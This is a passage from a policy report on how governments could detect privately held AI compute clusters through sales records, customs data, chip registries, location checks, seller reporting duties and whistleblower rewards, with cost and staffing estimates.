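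The Ohio owner has to stay hidden for longer, though. A smuggler needs secrecy only until the servers reach China, where American agents cannot seize them and selling them is legal. Police can act against a domestic cluster for as long as it runs, so an alarm a month after delivery could still allow them to stop a year-long training run.

Chinese demand also gives smugglers a large market. Epoch AI notes that resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. That margin covers the cost of front companies and brokers. A private group that wanted one hidden cluster would have to cover those costs itself, or pay the smugglers' prices and get perhaps half as many chips for the same budget.

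Some of the buyers may have acted for a state. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the FBI says Earthmade's owner allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. In the Megaspeed case, MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that US officials have disagreed about evidence that Chinese intelligence recruited the former executive, and that the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. The companies that placed the orders were nominally private in every case, so the cases are still a fair test of whether banks and sellers notice a private intermediary, but they are weaker evidence of what a group without a government's money or protection could manage.

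Export controls are also harder to enforce than a limit on ownership would be. They restrict where chips go and who uses them, so an investigator who finds a warehouse full of accelerators in Malaysia may have found nothing illegal. The official who saw Megaspeed's boxes in September 2024 faced roughly that situation. Under the draft treaty, the official could have established a violation during that visit if the owner had not registered.

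## Sales, customs and registry records that identify the chips

A company that ships accelerators has to know what it is shipping, while a bank can process the payment without knowing what was bought. Factories, server makers and resellers all record the model, quantity and customer. How much these records help a monitor depends on how often the chips change hands and whether each customer told the truth.

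### From Nvidia to the user

The Malaysian order described earlier included 48 H100s. Nvidia designs this chip and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it. An assembler mounts eight chips on a baseboard, and a server maker builds the baseboard into a server. The server may then pass through a distributor, which sells in bulk to other traders, and a reseller before it reaches the user. The table shows what each company would ordinarily record, though practice varies.

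| Company | Serial number | Price | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Each accelerator's | What its direct customer pays | The direct customer, and sometimes the intended user |
| Server maker | The server's, and those of the accelerators inside | The whole server's | A distributor, a reseller or a large user |
| Distributor | Usually only the server's | The whole server's | The reseller |
| Reseller | Usually only the server's | The whole server's | Whoever placed the order |
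| User | Both, if it keeps a good inventory | What it paid the reseller | None, unless it rents out or resells the chips |

No single company has records of the whole supply chain. Nvidia can identify the chip but may not know who uses it, while the reseller knows its customer but may have only the server's number. The server maker's assembly records show which chips went into which server. An investigator with legal power to obtain records from all these companies could combine them after a few requests. The Commerce Department did something similar when it asked Nvidia for records of Megaspeed's indirect purchases.

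These records usually trace chips only as far as a false name. In the Earthmade case, for example, the manufacturers' sales records may have been complete but still wrong about the users. Warranty repairs sometimes give a seller another clue, because the user has to provide the serial number and the request may come from an unexpected country. But someone hiding a cluster could go without repairs and accept that a few chips will fail each year.

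### Second-hand chips

Used chips are harder to trace. The buyer and seller in a lawful resale generally don't have to report it to Nvidia or a government. A marketplace such as Compute Exchange presumably knows both parties, but the only record of a private sale of five servers may be an invoice in the two companies' files. If the seller removes the accelerators from their servers first, the server's serial number no longer helps trace them.

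This gap matters most at the lowest reference budget, where buyers will probably rely on older or second-hand chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new American control on data centres covers later transfers of chips, whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. Records often don't track these transfers, so a third owner can break the rule with chips that BIS has no record of it owning.

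### What customs records show

Accelerators often cross a border on the way to their user, and somebody has to declare them. Most countries classify goods with the six-digit codes of the Harmonized System and may add further digits of their own. Four Federal Reserve economists, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, picked out three codes that cover most AI hardware:

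| Code | What it covers | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | A complete Nvidia server |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | The baseboard that holds eight accelerators |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | A graphics card |

All three codes also cover goods unrelated to AI. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but imports under it are far smaller than expected from TSMC's production for Nvidia. The economists think this is probably because most GPUs arrive inside graphics cards or servers, which have other codes.

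American customs rulings show that the server codes distinguish little between products. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *NY N359764* (2026) classified the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Nvidia accelerators and a price of several million dollars, under 8471.50.0150, a residual category called "Other". Three days later, *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026) put another product under the same code. This seems unlikely to change soon, because USITC's list of proposed changes to American trade codes, *484(f) spring 2026 statistical reporting numbers under consideration* (2026), includes no AI servers or GPUs.

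One tariff heading, 9903.79.01, does sort chips by performance. Since 15 January 2026, a notice from U.S. Customs and Border Protection has applied it to certain products from the three codes above. Products in the first group must have a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500 and meet a condition on memory speed. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The heading is for charging a tariff on American imports, and a much faster chip would fall outside the first group. But it shows that customs agencies can ask importers about performance if a law gives them a reason to.

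Even without a better code, customs officials can use the declared value to help identify AI servers. Earthmade's H100 servers cost about $281,000 each, many times the price of an ordinary server, so an official who divides a shipment's declared value by the number of units has a good chance of recognising them. This works less well for mixed shipments and not at all for false declarations.

Published trade statistics are too coarse to reveal a single buyer. De Soyres and colleagues counted $272 billion of trade under the three codes in the first half of 2025, up 65% on a year earlier. A $400 million purchase would be about 0.15% of that, and a $30 million purchase about 0.01%. Countries also classify the goods differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each reported roughly $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes combined,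 but the United States put most of it under 8471.50 and Taiwan put more under each of the other two. An analyst who compared one code at a time could mistake the mismatch for missing goods.

Records of individual shipments reveal much more because they usually name the importer. Outsiders learned the scale of Megaspeed's imports from customs records of this kind. Commercial databases sell some countries' records, but other countries keep theirs confidential. The United States publishes much of the data on ship cargoes but not on air freight, which carries a lot of expensive electronics.

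No customs record covers a sale within one country. When a California server maker imports baseboards, builds servers and sells them to a company in Ohio, customs learns about the baseboards and the server maker but not the company in Ohio. The same is true of sales across most of the European Union, where goods move between member states without customs declarations.

Public tenders can help identify chips already inside a country. *China’s Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) lists Chinese notices that name the chip, the buyer and often the supplier. In one, a research institute in Guangdong bought ten H100s from a Shenzhen company in April 2024. In another, the military's logistics department sought an eight-chip H100 server and insisted on "genuine licensed products". Like the contracts that C4ADS found, these notices exist because the buyers were public bodies.

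### BIS's November 2026 rule

The BIS interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 creates several new records of chip sales outside the United States. Its licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also covers transfers within those countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. The government can add countries later, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

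Recipients in the five countries do not need a licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. Instead, the exporter must send BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

A report contains far more information than a bank would learn from the payment, but it does not include the price or the chips' serial numbers. Without serial numbers, BIS could not use a report alone to show that a chip in a warehouse came from a particular sale. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so a sale early in the month can go unreported for about four weeks, longer than the $30 million cluster of H100s would need for a run of 10²⁴ operations.

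The rule's worldwide control on data centres applies if an exporter knows that a site will give companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Sites that pool their computing power count as a single site.

Exporters also have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. National Law Review describes a data centre's refusal to answer as a red flag that the exporter must resolve. Holland & Knight reads the rule more strictly, saying that a refusal creates a presumption that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Either way, exporters have a strong reason to collect ownership information that nobody collected systematically before, though its accuracy will depend on the customers' own answers.

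BIS also says that exporters already needed a licence before November if a restricted company was the real purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. If BIS is right, some rentals that companies believed were lawful may have been violations, and old sales records would become evidence.

The threshold is low enough to matter. About 750 installed H100s would cost $38 million, slightly more than the second reference budget, and could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. Using Bernstein's speeds, one Rubin rack would stay under the threshold and two would exceed it.

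But the rule is about foreign access to American technology, so it leaves out many private buyers:

| Private buyer | What the rule requires | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| An American-owned company with a cluster in Ohio | Nothing | Nothing |
| A German company with a cluster in Germany and no restricted customers | No licence | Usually nothing |
| An American company with a cluster in Malaysia | A monthly report from the exporter | The product, quantity and destination |
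| A Malaysian company with a cluster in Malaysia | A licence | Whatever the application contains |
| A German cloud company that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned company | A licence | Whatever the application contains |

A criminal group, a secretive billionaire or an AI developer that wanted to avoid a limit on clusters would be in the first or second row unless it chose a poor location. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the company files a report with BIS.

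### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia wants to collect some of the same information from buyers. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he also wants to know where each data centre is and who is behind it. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running.

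The plan responds to a problem Johari described, in which some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later sent them abroad again. Malaysia has required permits for such exports since July 2025, but the permit system identifies only the exporters who apply. A count of imports would at least give officials a number to compare with the GPUs in the data centre.

Electricity data could support that comparison, mainly by showing when chips may be missing. A site that has imported 8,000 H100s but draws 1 megawatt cannot be running most of them, so an inspector should ask where the rest are. Drawing the expected 8 megawatts is much weaker evidence that the chips are there, because other computers could be using the power. *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, from Tom's Hardware, makes a similar objection and adds that a lack of physical audits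 could undermine the law. The minister has not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

He has since narrowed the plan so that operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This still covers the accelerators that matter most today, but if Washington relaxes a control, Malaysia could also lose count of the chips it covered. The government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027.

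Customers will be harder to count than chips. The ministry does not yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers. According to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in the Jakarta Post, operators had not previously had to disclose these details, and most had confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators rent out only space and power and may not know who uses the chips in their buildings.

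### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry would combine these partial records by listing who holds each accelerator. Owners would update it whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 CNAS working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposes a registry for exported chips, along with inspections of a random sample. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would track new chips from production through sale and installation, even if they never crossed a border.

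The number of entries is manageable. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, fewer than the number of cars registered in the United Kingdom. A few companies make nearly all of the chips, so the registry could start with every chip that leaves a factory. If TSMC had made a million accelerators of some model and owners had registered 950,000 of them, officials would know which 50,000 were unaccounted for. Neither banks nor customs agencies have a total like this to check their records against.

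A registry could also make split purchases easier to find. In the earlier example, ten companies spent $3 million each to assemble a $30 million cluster. Each would hold about 60 H100s, and if the registry included addresses, either all ten would list the same building or at least one would have to give a false address. The registry might still list only the ten front companies and not the person behind them, but an investigator would know the size of the cluster and which address to visit.

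For a $2 million purchase, the design of the registry matters more. If only owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents had to register, three companies could split a $2 million cluster of 40 H100s and each stay below the limit. To enforce such a limit, a registry has to record every chip, including those of owners well below it. That burdens thousands of lawful small buyers in order to find a few unlawful ones.

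### Checking where a chip is

An owner can register a chip at one address and keep it at another, so several proposals add a location check. Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that could do this. The data-centre operator installs a program that sends Nvidia reports on the operator's GPUs. TechInformed, summarising a Reuters report, says the tool would estimate location from how long the program takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

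The physics is simple. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make it seem closer because the signal cannot travel any faster. Real connections are slower and less direct than this calculation assumes, so actual estimates would be less precise. Even an ideal check could not distinguish a chip in Kuala Lumpur from one in Singapore, let alone identify which building in Ohio a chip is in. The method is therefore much better suited to export controls than to a domestic limit on clusters.

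The check also works only if the answer comes from the chip itself and not from another machine nearby. With attestation, the chip signs its answer with a built-in cryptographic key, which proves that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia offers attestation for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. This method would therefore be least effective for hidden clusters of second-hand chips.

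On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software currently monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's count of frontier chips. The requirement would raise that share, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to firms that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or how the location checks will work, as TecnoAndroid points out in *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

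Resellers have some incentive to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said his company would adopt the software if it helped get their orders approved.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last of the necessary committee leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, but they have passed one every year for more than half a century.

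The industry's position has softened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. He said they never put this in writing.

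The act would probably take effect slowly, because the version that a House committee passed in March gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to this delay and to a provision that would let Commerce choose periodic audits of the customer's site instead of electronic checks. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The replicas in the Supermicro case suggest that such preparation is a serious concern.

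The act allows inventory monitoring, which is the closest it comes to a registry, but it covers only chips that go abroad. The House committee's version applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The two other chip bills attached to the defence package deal with sales to China and with chipmaking equipment. None of the three bills would require a private owner in the United States to register a cluster.

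### Chips already sold, and records that are false or stolen

The most obvious weakness of a registry is that millions of accelerators are already in use. One reply is that these older chips will matter less each year. Nvidia's data-centre sales have roughly doubled in a year. If sales had doubled every year before a registry started and kept doubling afterwards, the hardware sold before the start would make up half of all hardware sold, by value, after one year and a quarter after two. The older hardware's share of computing power would be even smaller, because newer chips are faster.

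This reply works better for large clusters than for small ones. Someone who needs 80,000 accelerators would find it increasingly hard to collect them from an old and shrinking supply, but 40 unregistered H100s will remain easy to obtain for years. Those chips will also become more useful as algorithms improve. At the central rate given earlier, 40 H100s could do in a year what 240 can do now.

A government could instead require existing owners to register by a deadline. Nvidia's and the server makers' records would show roughly who should register, at least for chips still with their first owner. Officials could then ask each first owner to produce the chips or say who bought them. Repeating this with each later buyer would trace some second-hand chips too, but it would fail wherever a company had closed or lost its files.

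False entries are a problem for new chips too, and random inspections are a fairly cheap way to catch them. If an owner has secretly sold 10% of 1,000 registered chips, an inspector who checks 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% are gone, the chance falls to 26%. For chips that support attestation, the inspector can also use it to confirm each chip's identity and detect replicas.

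Honest mistakes in a registry may be harder to deal with than lies. Owners swap faulty parts, merge with other companies and forget to report what they throw away. If 1% of 20 million entries were wrong, the errors would cover 200,000 chips, enough for 12,500 clusters of 16. An investigator could not treat every discrepancy as evidence of a hidden cluster, but 8,000 chips missing from one company would still stand out.

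The registry's data could also be stolen. A foreign government or a competitor could learn from it how much computing power each company has and where it is, and criminals could find buildings full of valuable, easily resold equipment. Tan recommends that Malaysia set up a secure, confidential reporting system before it collects the data. A registry could also store owners' names separately from addresses, so that one stolen file would be less useful. Thieves can already attack the sales systems of Nvidia and a few server makers, which hold much of this information, but a registry would hold all of it in one place and keep it up to date.

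## What monitoring would have to observe at each budget

Sellers know which chips they sold, registers sometimes show who owns the buyer, and landlords and lenders know where the largest clusters are. A monitor does not need all of this information for every purchase. The table lists roughly the least information that would let an investigator notice and locate a cluster, if nobody had falsified the records.

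| Budget | What to observe | Who has the information | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Each sale and resale: chip model, quantity, buyer, delivery address | Server makers, resellers, previous owners | Nobody reports a private resale |
| $30 million | The same reports, linked by beneficial owner and delivery site | Sellers, ownership registers | A nominee or a forwarding address hides the link |
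| $400 million | The linked reports, plus proof that the declared site and its power supply exist | Landlords, electricity companies, inspectors | The chips leave after the inspection |
| $4 billion | Who funds the build and who uses the chips | Lenders, cloud companies and their customers | The named user is acting for someone else |

At $2 million, the sale is almost the only thing to observe, because the building and the bank payment reveal little. A seller's report that a company has bought 40 H100s gives the size of the cluster directly. Previous owners would also have to report resales, because buyers with this budget will mostly find older chips. Reporting would have to start well below $2 million, because a buyer could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents by buying one eight-chip server from each of three sellers, at only about $328,000 per server.

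A $30 million purchase is large enough to be worth splitting among several companies. An office that filed each sales report separately could receive all of them without noticing that the chips formed one cluster. Matching the companies' beneficial owners would link one person's chips even if they were spread across several rented rooms, and matching delivery sites would reveal a shared building even if each company used a different nominee.

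A $400 million buyer is more likely to appear openly as a new cloud company, and its sales reports could be complete and accurate yet raise no suspicion. So the monitor would also need the site and power checks described earlier. OBON would have failed those checks if US officials are right that it lacked data-centre capacity.

At $4 billion, the building that houses the chips is usually already visible, and sales reports mainly confirm how many chips are in it. The monitor would still need loan files and customer contracts to learn who is financing the chips and who is using them.

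Bank records would be most useful after a sales report had raised a question. They show who really paid, so an investigator could learn that a shipping company was funding a server order, as allegedly happened at Earthmade.

### Following one $30 million purchase

Suppose the law requires owners to register any cluster above 100 H100s, which is close to one of the proposed limits. A buyer in Ohio wants 600 without registering them. The buyer has ten companies order seven or eight servers each, so none of them has more than 64 chips. Sellers must report every order to a single office when they accept it.

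| Step | What should happen | How the office could miss the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Each seller reports the chips, the buyer and the address | A seller ignores the rule, an employee is part of the scheme, or the chips come from an unreported resale |
| Owner match | Software finds companies with the same beneficial owner | The companies list nominees, or no register covers them |
| Site match | Software finds several companies using one building | The addresses belong to warehouses or freight companies |
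| Review | A reviewer sees 600 H100s and no registration | The reviewer takes the companies for unrelated tenants |
| Visit | An inspector counts the chips | The inspector arrives after the training run |

A bank investigator starts from one flagged company and follows its links, but the office would have all the reports in one place, so its software could compare every company with every other. Ten companies make 45 pairs. If each pair has a 10% chance of sharing something visible, as in the earlier splitting example, the chance that at least one pair does is 1 − 0.9⁴⁵, or 99%. Two linked companies would have about 120 H100s between them, which is over the limit. A more careful buyer might reduce the chance to 1% per pair, and the office would find a link only 36% of the time.

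The same search would link many lawful companies. Dozens of unrelated tenants can share a data centre, and hundreds of companies may use one law firm's address. A shared building would therefore justify asking the landlord who rents which room, but not much more.

How early a report arrives depends mostly on what triggers it. The 600 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in 20 days. If sellers had 15 days after payment to report, and the buyer paid 60 days after delivery, the report could arrive 75 days after delivery, when the buyer had already finished three runs. If sellers reported each order when they accepted it, and delivery took six weeks, the office would have six weeks to link the companies and visit the site before the chips were running.

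### Rules that already make sellers report

Governments already require some sellers to report on their customers. According to the IRS, the American tax authority, a US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash, in one payment or several related ones, must file Form 8300 within 15 days. Bank transfers do not count as cash, so a seller does not have to file the form when a company wires it $2 million for servers.

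Compliance is patchy. *Receive $10,000 in Cash at Your Business?* describes an Arizona car dealer that filed 116 forms for one year when it should have filed 382. Enforcement has been weak too. *The Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact* (2018), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), covers the programme that examines these businesses along with cheque cashers and money transmitters. Over three years, the programme spent about $97 million and assessed about $39 million in penalties. In a random sample of 140 closed cases, 105 ended with a letter listing the violations and no penalty. A business that expects only a letter has little reason to be careful, though penalties are a poor measure of how useful the forms are to investigators.

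FinCEN can impose stricter reporting through a geographic targeting order, which applies to chosen businesses in one area for up to 180 days. FinCEN (2015) used one on about 700 electronics exporters near Miami, because drug cartels were converting cash into goods and reselling them in South America. The order lowered the cash reporting threshold from $10,000 to $3,000 and required reports to include information about the transaction and the people involved. FinCEN renewed it for another 180 days from October 2015. Reed Smith (2015) compares the order to one issued to fashion businesses in the Los Angeles area in October 2014. Few results have been published. According to Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Reveals That Geographic Targeting Orders Are Generating Meaningful Intelligence*, FinCEN has said that its recent targeting orders produced leads and prosecutions, but that does not show how much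 the Miami order contributed.

The Miami order covered only cash. Congress widened FinCEN's power in 2017, so targeting orders can now cover wire transfers. FinCEN has applied this power to homes that companies buy without a mortgage. By 2020, title insurers in twelve metropolitan areas had to identify the people behind such purchases above $300,000, according to Willkie (2020).

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office, found that investigators used the reports filed under that order and generally wanted the requirement made permanent. But FinCEN took more than three years to begin examining its first title insurer for compliance, and it never assessed whether insurers were filing all the required reports.

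American opioid distributors must report orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), whatever their dollar value. The Department of Justice said in 2017 that the distributor McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado over five years and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson paid $150 million to settle. Distributors also had to report every sale of the main opioids, so the DEA had records of roughly 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012. The records were good enough for journalists to map the epidemic years later, but collecting them did not stop it.

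The European Union's rules on explosives precursors, chemicals used to make homemade bombs, also set no minimum sum for reporting suspicious transactions. Since 2021, sellers and online marketplaces have had to report these transactions to the national contact point within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who is vague about the intended use or wants an unusual quantity. The European Commission found in 2017 that an earlier version of the rules had increased reporting, though it is hard to know how many attacks this prevented.

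| Rule | Threshold | Known results | Would it cover a wire for servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8300 | $10,000 in cash | Patchy filing, few penalties | No |
| Miami electronics order, 2015 | $3,000 in cash | Leads from targeting orders as a group | No, but a new order could |
| Opioid distributors | Any suspicious order | 16 reports from 1.6 million orders at McKesson in Colorado | Only if the law covered servers |
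| EU explosives precursors | Any suspicious transaction | More reports, unknown effect on attacks | Only if the law covered servers |

The opioid case is a strong reason not to rely on sellers' suspicions. McKesson earned money from the orders it was supposed to question, and a server reseller would have the same conflict of interest. A duty to report every sale requires less judgement from the seller, but government staff would have to read the reports.

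FinCEN could run a fairly cheap trial by issuing a targeting order that required reports from server makers in one American region. It would need reasonable grounds to think that the reports served the purposes of the anti-money-laundering laws, and smuggling cases with laundering charges might supply those grounds. After 180 days, FinCEN could compare the reports with known cases to see whether they contained anything new.

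### How many reports, and how many people to read them

Nobody has published the number of accelerator orders by size, so an estimate needs several assumptions:

- Buyers other than the hyperscale companies spend $140 billion a year, as Nvidia's sales suggest.
- Their orders range from $100,000 to $10 billion, and each tenfold range accounts for the same amount of money, $28 billion.
- Two sellers report each order, usually the server maker and the reseller.
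- Software pairs the two reports, and a reviewer spends 2 hours on the order.
- One order in 20 needs another 60 hours of inquiry.
- Every order above $50 million gets a site check, which takes 100 hours.
- A reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

The second assumption gives a simple formula:

orders above a threshold = $28 billion ÷ (threshold × ln 10), or about $12.2 billion ÷ threshold.

| Reporting threshold | Orders a year | Reports a year | Longer inquiries | Reviewers |
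|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 24,300 | 48,600 | 1,215 | 91 |
| $5 million | 2,430 | 4,860 | 122 | 23 |
| $50 million | 240 | 480 | 12 | 16 |

Lowering the threshold from $50 million to $5 million produces ten times as many reports but requires only seven more reviewers, because site checks on large orders take up most of the reviewers' time. The lowest threshold needs 91 people. That number would rise to 228 if one order in five needed a longer inquiry, or to 182 if spending doubled again and order sizes stayed the same. Sales of used chips would also add reports, since Nvidia's revenue does not include them.

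American export enforcement already works on about this scale. BIS completed 1,840 checks on the users of exported goods in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The $500,000 threshold would require fewer, about 1,450 longer inquiries and site checks. However, only 54 of BIS's checks took place before shipment, and a system meant to stop a training run would need to do most of its checks early. At $250,000 a person, 91 reviewers would cost about $23 million a year. That is about a tenth of the $235 million for BIS in a bill the House passed in January, according to Lokmat Times' *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026).

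Staffing would therefore probably not be the main obstacle. Keeping reviewers attentive would be harder, because nearly all of the 1,215 inquiries would concern lawful buyers, for the base-rate reasons given earlier, and reviewers who almost never find anything tend to become less careful.

Dollar thresholds are also easy to stay under. The ten Ohio companies each spend about $3 million, so a $5 million threshold would miss all of them. Even a $500,000 threshold would miss an order for a single server, which costs less than that. A threshold based on the number of chips would work better, with related orders counted as one, as related transactions are for Form 8300.

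### Registering the largest clusters first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out the timetable for the registration deadlines mentioned earlier, starting with the largest clusters. At $50,400 per installed H100, the three reporting thresholds correspond to about 10, 100 and 1,000 chips, which makes them easy to compare with that timetable.

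| Deadline | Clusters to register (H100-equivalents) | Hardware cost of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | $500 million |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | $50 million |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | $5 million |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | $800,000 |
| Never | Single chips | – |

On day 1, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10, they would be reviewing server makers' sales records and interviewing people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, they would be moving clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into secured buildings, and they would spend the remaining time on the smallest clusters.

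The order makes sense because large clusters reach the training limits soonest and a few sites hold most of the chips. It also depends on work done before the agreement takes effect, when the authorities are supposed to be monitoring the locations of clusters of more than 1,000 chips. No government is known to have a complete list of these clusters.

The drafters are less confident in sales records for small clusters than the $2 million row of the first table might suggest. For domestic searches, they rate supply-chain tracking as very useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents and above, but only somewhat useful at 100 and at 16. At both smaller sizes, they rate four other methods higher: mandatory reporting by owners, paying owners to hand over chips, sting operations, and watching the black market.

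The difference is probably due to the age of the records. The treaty's authorities would be looking for chips that companies sold years earlier and that may have changed hands since. The records would be more current if sellers reported each new sale and resale. If they had done so for two years before an agreement, and sales kept doubling each year, about three-quarters of all the hardware by value would already be on record when the agreement began. The timetable could then allow much less than two years for the smallest clusters, though sting operations would still be useful for finding the older chips.

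### Buyers who rent, or buy elsewhere

If buying chips quietly becomes harder, some buyers will rent instead. Renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $800,000, and $30 million would rent more than 1,100 H100s for a year. Chip sellers would not report either rental, because the user buys no chips.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue for covering rentals. They propose that the US government require cloud companies to verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing, keep records, and report high-risk customers. Their main argument is that renting gives more precise control than selling, because a provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and suspend access at any time, while a server maker can do neither after selling a chip. They would adjust the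 threshold as AI develops, to avoid burdening customers who are far from the frontier.

This is persuasive, and a cloud company's check would often be better than a bank's because the company knows how much computing it is supplying. But a threshold set for frontier models would miss an $800,000 run, and a customer who divides work between several providers creates the same problem as a buyer who divides an order. To add up the total, one office would need reports from both the cloud providers and the chip sellers.

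Current American rules cover only part of the rental market. Under the November export rule, data centres abroad that already supply a significant volume of computing to companies from restricted countries have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Eastland says the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills in the defence package, has similar provisions on remote access by Chinese AI companies. The House has also passed a Remote Access Security Act. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, it would let the Commerce Department license remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

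The November rule would not affect an American group that rented 700 H100s in Ohio. Its threshold of about 750 H100s also limits the size of the cluster, not the length of the rental, and 700 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in under 17 days. Hours of use would be a better trigger for a limit on training.

Buyers could also turn to countries outside the system. Because a few companies design nearly all accelerators, a government could require reporting on their chips wherever they are sold, much as American export rules cover transfers inside other countries. The November rule puts some pressure on governments, since Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules. Accelerators from Huawei and other Chinese companies are a larger gap. This is partly why the draft treaty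 depends on China's cooperation, and its drafters list Huawei among the makers whose sales records the authorities would need.

### Rewards for insiders

Employees can expose a purchase that looks ordinary in every record. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people 10% to 30% of what the government collects when their original information leads to a fine for an export violation. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, protect the informant's identity and give an update every 30 days. Fines would fund the whole programme.

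A House committee approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. That version pays whistleblowers only when the collected fine exceeds $1 million, but people who are not US citizens can claim, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Their eligibility matters because many people who see diverted servers work in Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan. The Senate's bill was still pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and it is not among the three chip bills that Eastland says are joining the defence package. If it does not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

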